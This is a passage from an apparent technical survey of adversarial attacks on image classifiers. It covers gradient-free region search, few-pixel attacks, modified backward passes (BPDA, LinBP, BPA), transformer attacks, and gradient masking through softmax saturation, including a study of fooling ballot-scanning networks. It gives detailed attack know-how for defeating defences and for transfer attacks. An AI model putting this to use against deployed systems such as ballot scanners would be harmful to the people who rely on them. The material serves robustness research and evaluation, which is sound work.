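| MNIST, trained against changes limited per pixel | 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| Traffic signs, trained against changes limited per pixel | 1.25 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
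| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.2 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes limited per pixel | 1.0 | 33.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

In the third row, 10,000 restarts of PGD failed on more than half of the images, while the region search failed on almost none. The gradient attacks had made a fragile network look robust, at least to changes limited in length. The result doesn't measure the network's robustness under the per-pixel limit it was trained for. It also doesn't prove that switching caused PGD's failures, because the region search also starts from a different point, an image that the network already misclassifies.

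On CIFAR-10, the region search offered little or no advantage. It was within 1.4 points of the best attack at every budget in the main tests, and on the largest networks it differed from PGD by at most three points. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks are less robust, so even weaker attacks find small adversarial changes. The search was also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 images on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 55 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD took 18 hours for a single budget, so testing five would take about 90.

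### When every step is large

An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, gains little from small steps. Changing a pixel from black to white is a large step, and the gradient may not be accurate over that distance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures what such an attacker can still learn from the gradient.

Suppose the attack changes pixel $i$ by $v$, which has one number for each of the $C$ colour channels. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at that pixel and $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin, then

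$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel changes. The error doesn't shrink, because the move doesn't. The gradient guarantees an improvement only if it predicts a gain larger than $\lambda_i C / 2$. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the edge of each region, so the bound holds only approximately, and the study measured reliability directly instead of estimating $\lambda_i$.

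It ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, stopped it partway, and compared the gradient's predictions with the true change in the margin for each possible move. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions matched perfectly, 0 means they were useless, and a negative value means they were misleading.

| What the gradient predicts | Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against few-pixel attacks | Five ImageNet networks |
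|---|---|---|---|
| How much changing a new pixel helps (correlation) | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.21 to 0.04 |
| Which new pixels help most (rank correlation) | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Which changed pixels matter most (rank correlation) | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 0.43 to 0.65 |
| The best of eight extreme colours (12.5% by chance) | 26% to 36% | 13% and 11% | 15% to 23% |

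The pixels with the largest predicted gains can be the worst choices. On a robust ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the gradient predicted that changing one of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but the margin rose by 0.053.

The attack built on these measurements uses the gradient only to propose changes. At each step, it restores some of the changed pixels and changes others instead, choosing both at random but favouring those the gradient ranks highly. It follows the ranking more closely when choosing pixels to restore, because that ranking is often more reliable than the one for pixels to add. It sets each new pixel's colour from the signs of the gradient. It then runs the network on the new image and keeps the change only if the loss improves.

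Removing this check weakened the attack far more than any other change the study tested. When the attack accepted every suggestion, as PGD does, it left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken. Choosing pixels uniformly instead of using the gradient left only 0.5 to 1.3 points more unbroken on five CIFAR-10 settings, and choosing colours at random left 0.9 to 2.5 points more.

A simplified calculation in the same study shows why the check matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker may change 20, and the attack succeeds when at least ten of the changed pixels are helpful. With a useless gradient, an attack that accepts every suggested change succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements succeeds in about 300 steps.

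The standard evaluation for few-pixel attacks combines two versions of PGD with a random search that doesn't use gradients. The new attack came within one point of the combination, or beat it, in 17 of 18 main settings. It used at most the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the combination.

Whether PGD or random search was the stronger separate attack depended on the network. On the two networks trained against few-pixel attacks, the PGD versions left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, while random search left 35% on one and 61% on the other. On an image transformer for ImageNet, random search left 40.3%, the better PGD version 30.5%, and the new attack 26.4%.

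It remains unexplained why gradient guidance helped on the second of the networks trained against few-pixel attacks, where the gradient's predictions were worse than useless by every measure in the table. The new attack left 58.0% of images unbroken there, 3.4 points fewer than the random search, and replacing its gradient-guided choices with random ones made it weaker.

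## What does an attacker gain by changing only the backward pass?

An attacker can run the forward pass as usual and replace a layer's derivative with another function in the backward pass. A wrong gradient may waste steps, but it can't produce a false success, because the attacker checks each altered image with an ordinary forward pass.

### Rules for making pictures

Researchers first changed ReLU's backward pass to draw saliency maps, which show the pixels that matter to a network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 with Deconvnet, and Springenberg and colleagues in 2015 with guided backpropagation. These methods differ mainly in the rule they use at each ReLU, according to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). The table uses the formulas in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020)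 and the four units from the ReLU section, with pre-activations $(2, -1, 0.5, -3)$ and signals $(0.4, -0.7, -0.1, 0.9)$.

| Method | What a unit passes down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | $\delta$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | (0.4, 0, −0.1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | $\max(0, \delta)$ | (0.4, 0, 0, 0.9) |
| Guided backpropagation | $\delta$ if $z > 0$ and $\delta > 0$, otherwise 0 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |

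Deconvnet ignores the pre-activation, so even the unit at −3 passes on its signal. Guided backpropagation combines the other two rules, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Blocking the negative signals gives sharper pictures, according to *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016).

An attacker needs those negative signals because they show which units to weaken. In the nine-pixel network, the signal from the loss to filter A is −0.33, and every unit of filter B is off. Guided backpropagation would block the signal at both filters, so the input gradient would be zero.

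### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* made the changed backward pass into a general attack called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Its targets were defences that contain a step with no useful derivative. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the layer $f$ whose derivative is missing or useless.
2. Choose a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f(x)$.
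3. Run the forward pass with $f$.
4. Run the backward pass with the derivative of $g$ in place of that of $f$.
5. Take an ordinary attack step with the resulting gradient, and repeat from step 3.

In the simplest case, the defence cleans the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image $f(x)$ looks much like $x$. The attacker can then use $g(x) = x$, whose derivative is 1. If $C$ is the classifier, then

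$$\nabla_x\, C(f(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u\, C(u)\,\big|_{u = f(x)}$$

For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the true input gradient is zero. BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the original image. This treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass, a method known as the straight-through estimator.

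Each step uses a slightly wrong gradient, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with an exact gradient. Using $g$ in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another.

The method also works on networks that already have a derivative, if another function gives a more useful gradient. The next three rules apply this idea to ReLU.

### ADV-ReLU: reopening a few units

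*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies two cases in which ReLU's derivative misleads an attacker who wants to raise the loss.

In "wrong blocking", a unit's pre-activation is just below zero and the unit receives a large positive gradient in the backward pass. Turning the unit on would raise the loss, but ReLU blocks the gradient. In the nine-pixel network, for example, the top-left unit of B has a pre-activation of −0.1, and the loss's derivative with respect to B's pooled output is about 1.3.

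"Over transmission" occurs when a unit is just above zero and receives a large negative signal. The gradient predicts a gain from lowering the unit, but the unit soon turns off and the gain stops. With a pre-activation of 0.01 and a signal of −5, the attacker can gain at most 0.05.

Their method, ADV-ReLU, ranks the units in each layer and changes the derivative for only a small share $s$ of them:

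- Among off units with $\delta > 0$, it sets the derivative to 1 for those with the highest $cz + \delta$.
- Among on units with $\delta < 0$, it sets the derivative to 0 for those with the highest $-(cz + \delta)$.

The constant $c$ balances closeness to zero against the strength of the signal. Liu and colleagues mostly used $c = 1$ and $s = 0.01$. The rule treats positive and negative signals differently, so the changed gradient of $-L$ isn't the negative of the changed gradient of $L$. The attacker therefore has to write the attack as maximizing a quantity rather than minimizing one.

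Liu and colleagues tested ADV-ReLU on 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks, measuring the average length of the changes that fooled each network. It shortened FGSM's changes by 0.3% to 18.7%. The gains were small for the stronger attacks. ADV-ReLU shortened I-FGSM's changes by 1.0% to 6.9%, and it shortened those of Carlini and Wagner's attack by 3.1% to 4.3% on three networks but lengthened them by 1.1% and 1.3% on the other two. On a ResNet-101, reopening more than 0.5% of the eligible off units made the attack much worse.

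The rule also improved transfer. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source model, I-FGSM's success rate against Inception-v4 rose from 77.7% to 84.7%. But the budget was 0.3 per pixel, about 19 times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate barely changed, from 48.8% to 48.9%.

### LinBP: ignoring ReLU in the later layers

Guo et al. started from Goodfellow et al.'s idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave much like linear models. If so, a more linear source model should produce adversarial examples that transfer better. Guo et al. deleted every ReLU in the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared several ways of computing the gradient. The table gives success rates in per cent against a wide ResNet, at a perturbation budget of 0.03.

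| Gradient from | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| The original VGG-19 | 39.52 | 64.32 |
| VGG-19 without the later ReLUs | 28.70 | 76.70 |
| The same, after the best amount of further training | 55.38 | 91.36 |
| The original VGG-19, ignoring the later ReLUs only in the backward pass | 55.64 | 91.60 |

The last row is linear backpropagation, or LinBP. It does about as well as the retrained network without any training, and the forward pass keeps its accuracy. For the network with two hidden layers from the ReLU section, LinBP applied to the second hidden layer computes

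$$\tilde\nabla_x L = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top W_3^\top (p - e_t)$$

The true gradient has the mask $D_2$ between $W_2^\top$ and $W_3^\top$. Without it, every unit in that layer passes on its whole signal.

Networks with shortcuts need a correction. For a block that computes $z + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 z)$, the true derivative is $I + W_2 D W_1$. Removing $D$ makes the second term larger, so more of the gradient flows through the weights and relatively less through the shortcut. An earlier study had found that gradient through the shortcuts helps transfer. LinBP therefore uses $I + \alpha W_2 W_1$, with

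$$\alpha = \frac{\|W_2 D W_1\|}{\|W_2 W_1\|}$$

which gives the term back its original size. If every unit in the block is on, $\alpha = 1$ and the rule is the same as ordinary backpropagation.

On CIFAR-10, LinBP raised I-FGSM's average success rate against five other networks from 51.5% to 78.4%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the source and the same budget, it rose from 22.2% to 46.2%. Guo and colleagues changed the backward pass only in the last eight blocks of that network. The strongest earlier methods they tested, which enlarge changes in hidden layers, reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 and 41.0% on ImageNet.

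LinBP also improved attacks on the source model, VGG-19. One FGSM step fooled it on 66.68% of images with the true gradient and on 92.50% with LinBP, so for a step that large, the true gradient gave a less effective attack direction.

### BPA: smooth slopes for ReLU and max-pooling

Wang and colleagues' Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) replaces ReLU's derivative with that of SiLU, $\sigma(z)\big(1 + z(1-\sigma(z))\big)$. A unit with input −0.1 then passes back 45% of the gradient it receives, one at −1 passes back 7%, and one far below zero passes back almost none. Like LinBP, BPA changes only the later ReLU layers.

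For max-pooling, each position in a window $w$ receives a share of the signal:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \;\to\; \frac{e^{t x_i}}{\sum_{j \in w} e^{t x_j}}$$

The shares add up to 1, and the temperature $t$ sets how strongly they are weighted towards the largest value. At $t = 0$ the rule is the same as average-pooling's, and as $t$ grows it approaches max-pooling's usual rule. For the values 3, 2, 4 and 5 with $t = 1$, the shares are 0.09, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.64. With $t = 10$, which Wang and colleagues used for ResNet-50, the share for the 5 is nearly 1, but in a window of two values that differ by 0.1, the smaller one still has a share of 27%.

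The table gives the success rates of PGD images made on ResNet-50 with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The last target is an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from several other networks.

| Backward pass | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.34% | 36.86% | 5.52% |
| LinBP | 27.22% | 59.34% | 7.88% |
| BPA, max-pooling rule only | 20.26% | 44.66% | 7.74% |
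| BPA, ReLU rule only | 29.38% | 62.80% | 8.90% |
| BPA, both rules | 35.36% | 70.70% | 12.40% |

ResNet-50 has a single max-pooling layer, so a gain of about four points on Inception-v3 from that layer alone is notable.

The published results for LinBP don't agree. Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with VGG-19 as the source and a budget of 8/255 (0.031). With the backward pass unchanged, the average success rate over five targets was 52.4%, close to Guo and colleagues' 51.5%. LinBP raised it to only 54.1%, compared with 78.4% in Guo and colleagues' test. BPA reached 59.1%. Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps and Wang and colleagues normally ran ten, which may explain part of the difference. BPA's lead over LinBP may therefore depend on the settings.

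### Adding and removing zeros

Wang and colleagues also tested whether zeros in the backward pass reduce transfer. In one experiment on ResNet-50, they set a random share of the gradient to zero between two stages of the network. In two others, they replaced a random share of the zeros in the derivative of ReLU or max-pooling with ones. The attack was MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that follows a running sum of past gradients. The table gives its average success rate over nine target networks, in per cent.

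| Share changed | Gradient set to zero | ReLU zeros set to one | Max-pooling zeros set to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 26.2 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| 50% | 25.2 | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| 90% | 20.1 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

For ReLU, most of the gain comes from replacing the first half of the zeros. For max-pooling, success peaks when around 30% of the zeros are replaced. When all are replaced, it is slightly lower than when none are, although the paper describes it as still higher. Setting every zero to one treats all positions in a window alike, including those that would need a large change to become the maximum.

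Removing half of the gradient at random lowers the attack's success rate by only 1.5 points, and removing 90% leaves three quarters of the original rate. Replacing 30% of max-pooling's zeros at random left the average success rate with PGD at 17.6%, while BPA's softmax rule raised it to 21.7%. Which positions receive the signal seems to matter more than how many do.

### The nine-pixel network again

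In the worked example, PGD never found the adversarial image because filter B was off and sent back no gradient. Suppose the attacker sets ReLU's slope to 1. All four of B's outputs are zero after ReLU, so they tie in the pooling window, and the first-index rule sends the signal of −4 to the top-left unit. The gradient of the margin becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

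One step of 0.2 per pixel lowers pixel (1,1) to 0, raises pixel (2,2) to 1.0, and sets pixels (2,3) and (3,3) to 0.5. This is the image that PGD did not find, and its margin is −0.7.

The attack's success depends on how the backward pass handles the tie. If the attacker divides the signal equally among the four tied outputs, each gets −1. The centre pixel receives −1 from B's top-left output and +1 from its bottom-right one. These cancel, leaving only the +1 from filter A. The step therefore lowers the centre pixel, B stays off, and the margin is 0.3.

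Swapping the two layers changes this. As the section on max-pooling showed, ReLU and max-pooling give the same output and the same true gradient in either order, but the order matters when the backward pass is changed. If pooling comes first, it compares the pre-activations −0.1, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.8, so there is no tie, and it selects −0.1, the unit closest to turning on. The table gives the margin after one step from the clean image. The margin starts at 0.7, and a negative value means the attack succeeded.

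| Backward rule | ReLU, then pooling | Pooling, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU slope 1, first tied position wins | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| ReLU slope 1, signal split between ties | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| SiLU slope and softmax weights, $t = 10$ | 0.1 | −0.7 |

ReLU discards the information about which of B's units was closest to turning on. SiLU's slope recovers some of it, because the top-left unit passes back 45% of its share of the gradient and the others pass back at most 14%. In this example, that isn't enough to outweigh filter A.

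### Why does a wrong gradient transfer better?

The true gradient is exact for the source model at one image. The target model has different weights and masks, so a change to the image that relies on fine details of the source may not affect the target. A cruder gradient might keep the part that the two networks share, and researchers have tried to identify that part.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to linearity, which their experiment with the deleted ReLUs only partly supports. Deleting the ReLUs without retraining made FGSM transfer worse, so a source model also has to be accurate. Long retraining reduced the benefit too, although the network stayed just as linear. Linearity alone doesn't explain why SiLU's varying slope beat LinBP's slope of 1 on all nine targets, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, when Wang and colleagues changed only the ReLU layers.

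Wang and colleagues instead blame truncation: the zeros in the backward pass weaken the link between the input gradient and the loss. To measure that link, they take a step along the gradient $g$ and compute

$$\frac{L(x + \epsilon g) - L(x)}{\epsilon}$$

The measure averaged 240.51 over 1,000 images with BPA and 149.23 with the ordinary gradient, but it doesn't correct for the length of $g$. For a very small step, it equals the inner product of $g$ with the true gradient, which for a given length of $g$ is largest when $g$ points along the true gradient. BPA's higher average must therefore come from a longer gradient or from a step large enough to leave the linear region, and neither shows that BPA's direction is better for another network.

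Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, studied how quickly LinBP reaches its goal. They considered a network $V\,\text{ReLU}(Wx)$ with random normal weights and $d$ hidden units. The attacker wants to reach an ideal adversarial image $x^*$, and the loss is half the squared distance between the network's outputs at $x$ and $x^*$. If $\Theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x^*$, the average gradients over the random weights are

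$$\text{true:}\quad \frac{d}{2}(x - x^*) + \frac{d}{2\pi}\Big(\Theta x^* - \frac{\|x^*\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta \; x\Big) \qquad\quad \text{LinBP:}\quad \frac{d}{2}(x - x^*)$$

On average, LinBP points straight at $x^*$, while the true gradient has an extra term that tilts it away. Li and colleagues prove that, after the same number of small enough steps, LinBP's image is on average at least as close to $x^*$ as the true gradient's image. The condition on the step size gets harder to meet as the number of steps grows.

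The theorem concerns a single network, so it explains speed in a white-box attack, not transfer. The experiments are consistent with this. After five I-FGSM steps on CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the true gradient with LinBP raised the success rate from 71.37% to 97.80% on a VGG-16 and from 66.97% to 90.23% on a ResNet-50. After 500 steps, both methods reached 100%. Li and colleagues also divided each gradient by its largest entry instead of taking its sign, so most pixels moved by less than a full step. This slows the attack and may favour a more evenly spread gradient.

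Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, look for one explanation that covers LinBP and eleven other methods. They divide the change to the image into regions and measure the interaction between each pair, which is the increase in loss from changing both regions minus the sum of the increases from changing each alone. In the nine-pixel network, pixels (1,1) and (2,2) interact strongly. Lowering pixel (1,1) to 0 cuts the margin by 0.4, and raising pixel (2,2) to 1.0 cuts it by 0.2, but doing both cuts it by 1.0. The additional 0.4 exists only because of where filter B's threshold lies, which might be different in another network.

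On 50 ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues found that changes with smaller interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets. They attribute this to which wrong classes the attack favours. If the source model's second choice for a cat is "dog", a multi-step attack pushes hard towards "dog", which helps little against a target model whose second choice is "horse". An attack that raises several wrong classes evenly has smaller interactions and is more likely to fool the target. Penalising interactions during the attack also improved transfer, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

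The proofs rest on assumptions that fit ReLU networks poorly. They keep only the first two terms of the loss's Taylor expansion, ignore the sign and clipping operations, and assume that the attack switches few units. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, a single FGSM step switched 7.73% of the ReLU units. Zhang and colleagues also start from an earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer worse than single-step ones, but Guo and colleagues found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 tests.

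### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no ReLU or max-pooling layers to change, and Wang and colleagues name this as a limit of BPA. It cuts the image into $N$ patches and represents each as a vector, or token. In every block, the tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens, and then

$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt D}\Big) \qquad\qquad Z = AV$$

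where $D$ is the length of each token's vector. The attention map $A$ sets how much each token takes from every other one. A small fully connected network with GELU follows.

Attacks on vision transformers change other parts of the backward pass. PNAPO blocks the gradient through the attention maps, updates only some patches at each step, and adds a term that enlarges the perturbation. TGR removes extreme values from the gradients inside each block, and GNS refines this by normalising and rescaling the mild ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares these three attacks with the method it introduces, FPR, which changes the source model's forward pass.

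FPR has two parts. The first multiplies each entry of some attention maps by a random number between $1 - d$ and $1 + d$, with $d$ around 25 to 30, and applies softmax again. The second adds a fraction of the previous step's tokens to the current ones:

$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

where $E_t$ is a block's output at step $t$, $\eta$ is 0.2 to 0.3 and $s$ is 0.6 to 0.8. BPDA failed or became much weaker when the attacker changed the forward pass too, but its goal was to fool that same network. A transfer attack needs only a source model that resembles its targets.

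Ren and colleagues made the adversarial images on a standard transformer, ViT-B, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16 brightness levels. They tested the images on 12 other transformers and convolutional networks, and on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Average over 12 other networks | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| With PNAPO | 68.8% | 45.6% |
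| With TGR | 76.9% | 49.7% |
| With GNS | 77.3% | 49.2% |
| With FPR | 84.3% | 50.7% |

The truncation account doesn't easily explain these results. Cutting the gradient through the attention maps, without PNAPO's other changes, raised average success from 50.9% to 60.6%, so removing signal helped here. Linearity explains them better. If $A$ is held fixed, $Z = AV$ is linear in $V$, so the cut makes the backward pass more linear, much as LinBP does. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because FPR's random attention maps alone reached 80.3% and still let some gradient through. Ren and colleagues mainly credit the randomness, which acts like attacking many slightly different models and keeps the perturbation from fitting one of them too closely.

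Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, FPR added only 6.8 points to MI-FGSM's success rate, compared with 33.4 points on the other networks.

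## Does a zero gradient make a network safe?

A zero gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and an attacker can make larger ones. In the nine-pixel network, filter B sent back no gradient, but turning B on was the way to fool the network.

The input gradient can be zero, or too inaccurate to help, for four main reasons:

- Every path from the pixels to the loss runs through an off unit or a losing position in a pooling window.
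- The softmax gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the signal at the logits to zero.
- The network contains an operation that jumps, such as rounding. Its derivative is zero between the jumps and doesn't exist at them.
- The network computes a gradient as part of its answer. The attacker then has to differentiate that gradient, and ReLU's second derivative is zero.

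Blocked gradient paths alone can't protect a useful classifier. Bolte and Pauwels proved that adding up the computed slopes along a straight line between two inputs gives the exact change in a ReLU network's output, so a network with a zero gradient everywhere has a constant output. If the network classifies one image correctly and a nearby one incorrectly, its margin changes between them, so the margin's gradient can't be zero all along the line connecting them.

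With the other three causes, the computed gradient can be zero all the way from the original image to an adversarial one. Rounding can produce a zero where exact arithmetic would give a nonzero slope, and a function that changes only in jumps has zero slope between them.

### How confidence hides the gradient

With two classes and a logit margin of $M$, the backward signal for the true class $t$ is

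$$p_t - 1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}} - 1 \approx -e^{-M}$$

so the signal shrinks quickly as the network gets more confident. A small signal is no problem in itself, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the input gradient. The trouble starts when the computer rounds it to zero.

In 32-bit floating point, the first number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, so $1 + e^{-M}$ rounds to 1 once $e^{-M}$ falls below about $2^{-24}$. This happens at a margin of $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. From a margin of about 17, the program computes $p_t = 1$ and a signal of $1 - 1 = 0$ for the true class.

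The signal for each of the other classes is its probability. The program doesn't subtract 1 from it, so it stays nonzero at much larger margins. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ at full precision, which corresponds to a margin of about 87. Subnormal numbers, which have less precision, extend this to about 104 if the hardware uses them.

| Logit margin | Signal for the true class, exact | Signal for the true class, 32 bits | Signal for the other class, 32 bits |
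|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 16 | $-1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $-1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 20 | $-2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 50 | $-1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| 110 | $-1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

Between margins of about 17 and 87, the attack usually still has a gradient, but it is wrong because it only raises the other logits and is missing the term that would lower the true one. In exact arithmetic the gradient terms at the logits add up to zero, so a program could recover the missing term by summing the others and changing the sign.

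The nine-pixel network shows how this can make attacks fail. Multiplying every weight and constant in its last layer by 25 leaves every classification unchanged but raises the clean image's margin from 0.7 to 17.5. The true class's signal then rounds to zero. The other class's signal is about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, but it goes to filter B, whose units are all off. The input gradient is therefore exactly zero, and FGSM and PGD return the clean image unchanged, whatever the budget. The network still misclassifies the adversarial image from the worked example.

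### Ballot scanners with no gradient

Ordinary training alone can produce such margins. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has marked the oval, or bubble, beside a name on a paper ballot. They considered an attack by a compromised printing company, which prints bubbles that look empty to the voter but that the scanner counts as marked. They estimate that an attack that works on 10% of bubbles could shift a close race by 2.5 percentage points if 12% of voters leave that race blank.

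The images are small (40 by 50 pixels) and the task is easy. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99.9% of plain bubbles correctly, and many were extremely confident. For one mark, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98. The probability of the wrong class is then about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is below the range that 32-bit floats represent at full precision, and Mahmood and colleagues got a gradient of exactly zero. For a similar-looking mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of about 37. The true class's signal is zero at 32 bits, but the other class's signal is $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, so the gradient was not zero.

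They then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. In a ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000. In a small network with three convolutional layers, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones. In a linear classifier, it was never zero.

Graphics processors can make this worse, because by default PyTorch lets them use a faster format with only 10 bits after the leading digit. But zero gradients also occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test 64 bits. They point out that a random start doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the gradient can be zero again at the next step.

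### A loss that doesn't saturate

An attacker can avoid the softmax by differentiating the logits directly. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss for this purpose in 2020. If $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ are all the logits in decreasing order, the attacker maximises

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

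The numerator is the margin. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by 25 leaves the loss unchanged. For logits of 60, 20 and 10, with the first class correct, the loss is $-40/50 = -0.8$. Its derivatives with respect to the three logits are −0.004, 0.02 and −0.016, which a computer can easily store. With the cross-entropy loss, the computed derivatives would be 0, $4 \times 10^{-18}$ and $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

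The formula needs a third-largest logit, so it works only with three or more classes. Using the second-largest instead would not help with two classes, because the numerator and denominator would both equal the margin for every correctly classified image. The loss would then be −1 for all of these images, and its gradient would be zero.

Ballot scanning has two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and kept the negative margin, $-(z_y - z_{\text{other}})$. Its derivatives with respect to $z_y$ and $z_{\text{other}}$ are always −1 and 1. The margin depends on the scale of the logits, but this doesn't affect a sign-based attack.

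The table shows accuracy in per cent on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each cell lists the result for the cross-entropy loss, then for the modified DLR loss. "Borderline marks" are artificial images close to the threshold between a mark and an empty bubble, which Mahmood and colleagues added to the training data.

| Network and training data | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
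|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, plain bubbles | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 50.0 | 100 / 0 |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 16.8 / 0 | 64.7 / 0 | 64.5 / 0 | 64.4 / 0 |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | 100 / 100 | 49.2 / 49.5 | 0 / 0 | 45.3 / 0 |
| Three-layer network, with borderline marks | 100 / 100 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 49.8 / 0 | 50.0 / 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker change the image into any other image, so any accuracy above zero in the last column means the attack failed. The cross-entropy attack failed on every image for the first ResNet-20.

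The two ResNets show that a zero gradient is weak evidence of robustness. Both looked much stronger than they were when attacked with cross-entropy. Under the modified loss, the one trained on plain bubbles still classified 99.5% of images correctly at 16/255, while the other got none right at 4/255.

Lee and Chandrakasan found gradient masking in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, where a near-zero loss left the attack with almost no gradient. Mahmood and colleagues later found a stronger form in classifiers without a defence, and believe they were the first to see gradient masking there.

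Printing weakened many of the attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the three-layer network misread every altered empty bubble in digital form but none after printing and scanning. The linear classifier misread all of them in both cases. None of the networks came from a real ballot scanner.

### Defences that broke the gradient

Defensive distillation, an early defence, saturated the softmax. It divided the logits by a large constant, the temperature, during training but not afterwards. The network had learned logits large enough to compensate for the division, so removing it made the margins between them many times larger. The success rate of the attacks of the time fell from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attacked the logits instead of the softmax output and succeeded every time.

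Other defences broke the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. The study broke six of those completely and one partly, and sorted the causes into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, because of a jump or numerical instability.
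- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that makes random choices, so a single gradient reflects only one of them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that processes the image through another network many times before classifying it.

Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually don't change the row. The attackers used BPDA with a ramp, in which each entry rises gradually instead of jumping.

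The attacks on random defences averaged gradients over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation. The table shows the drop in accuracy for four defences. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031, except against the input transformations, where the limit was on the overall length of the change.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
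|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
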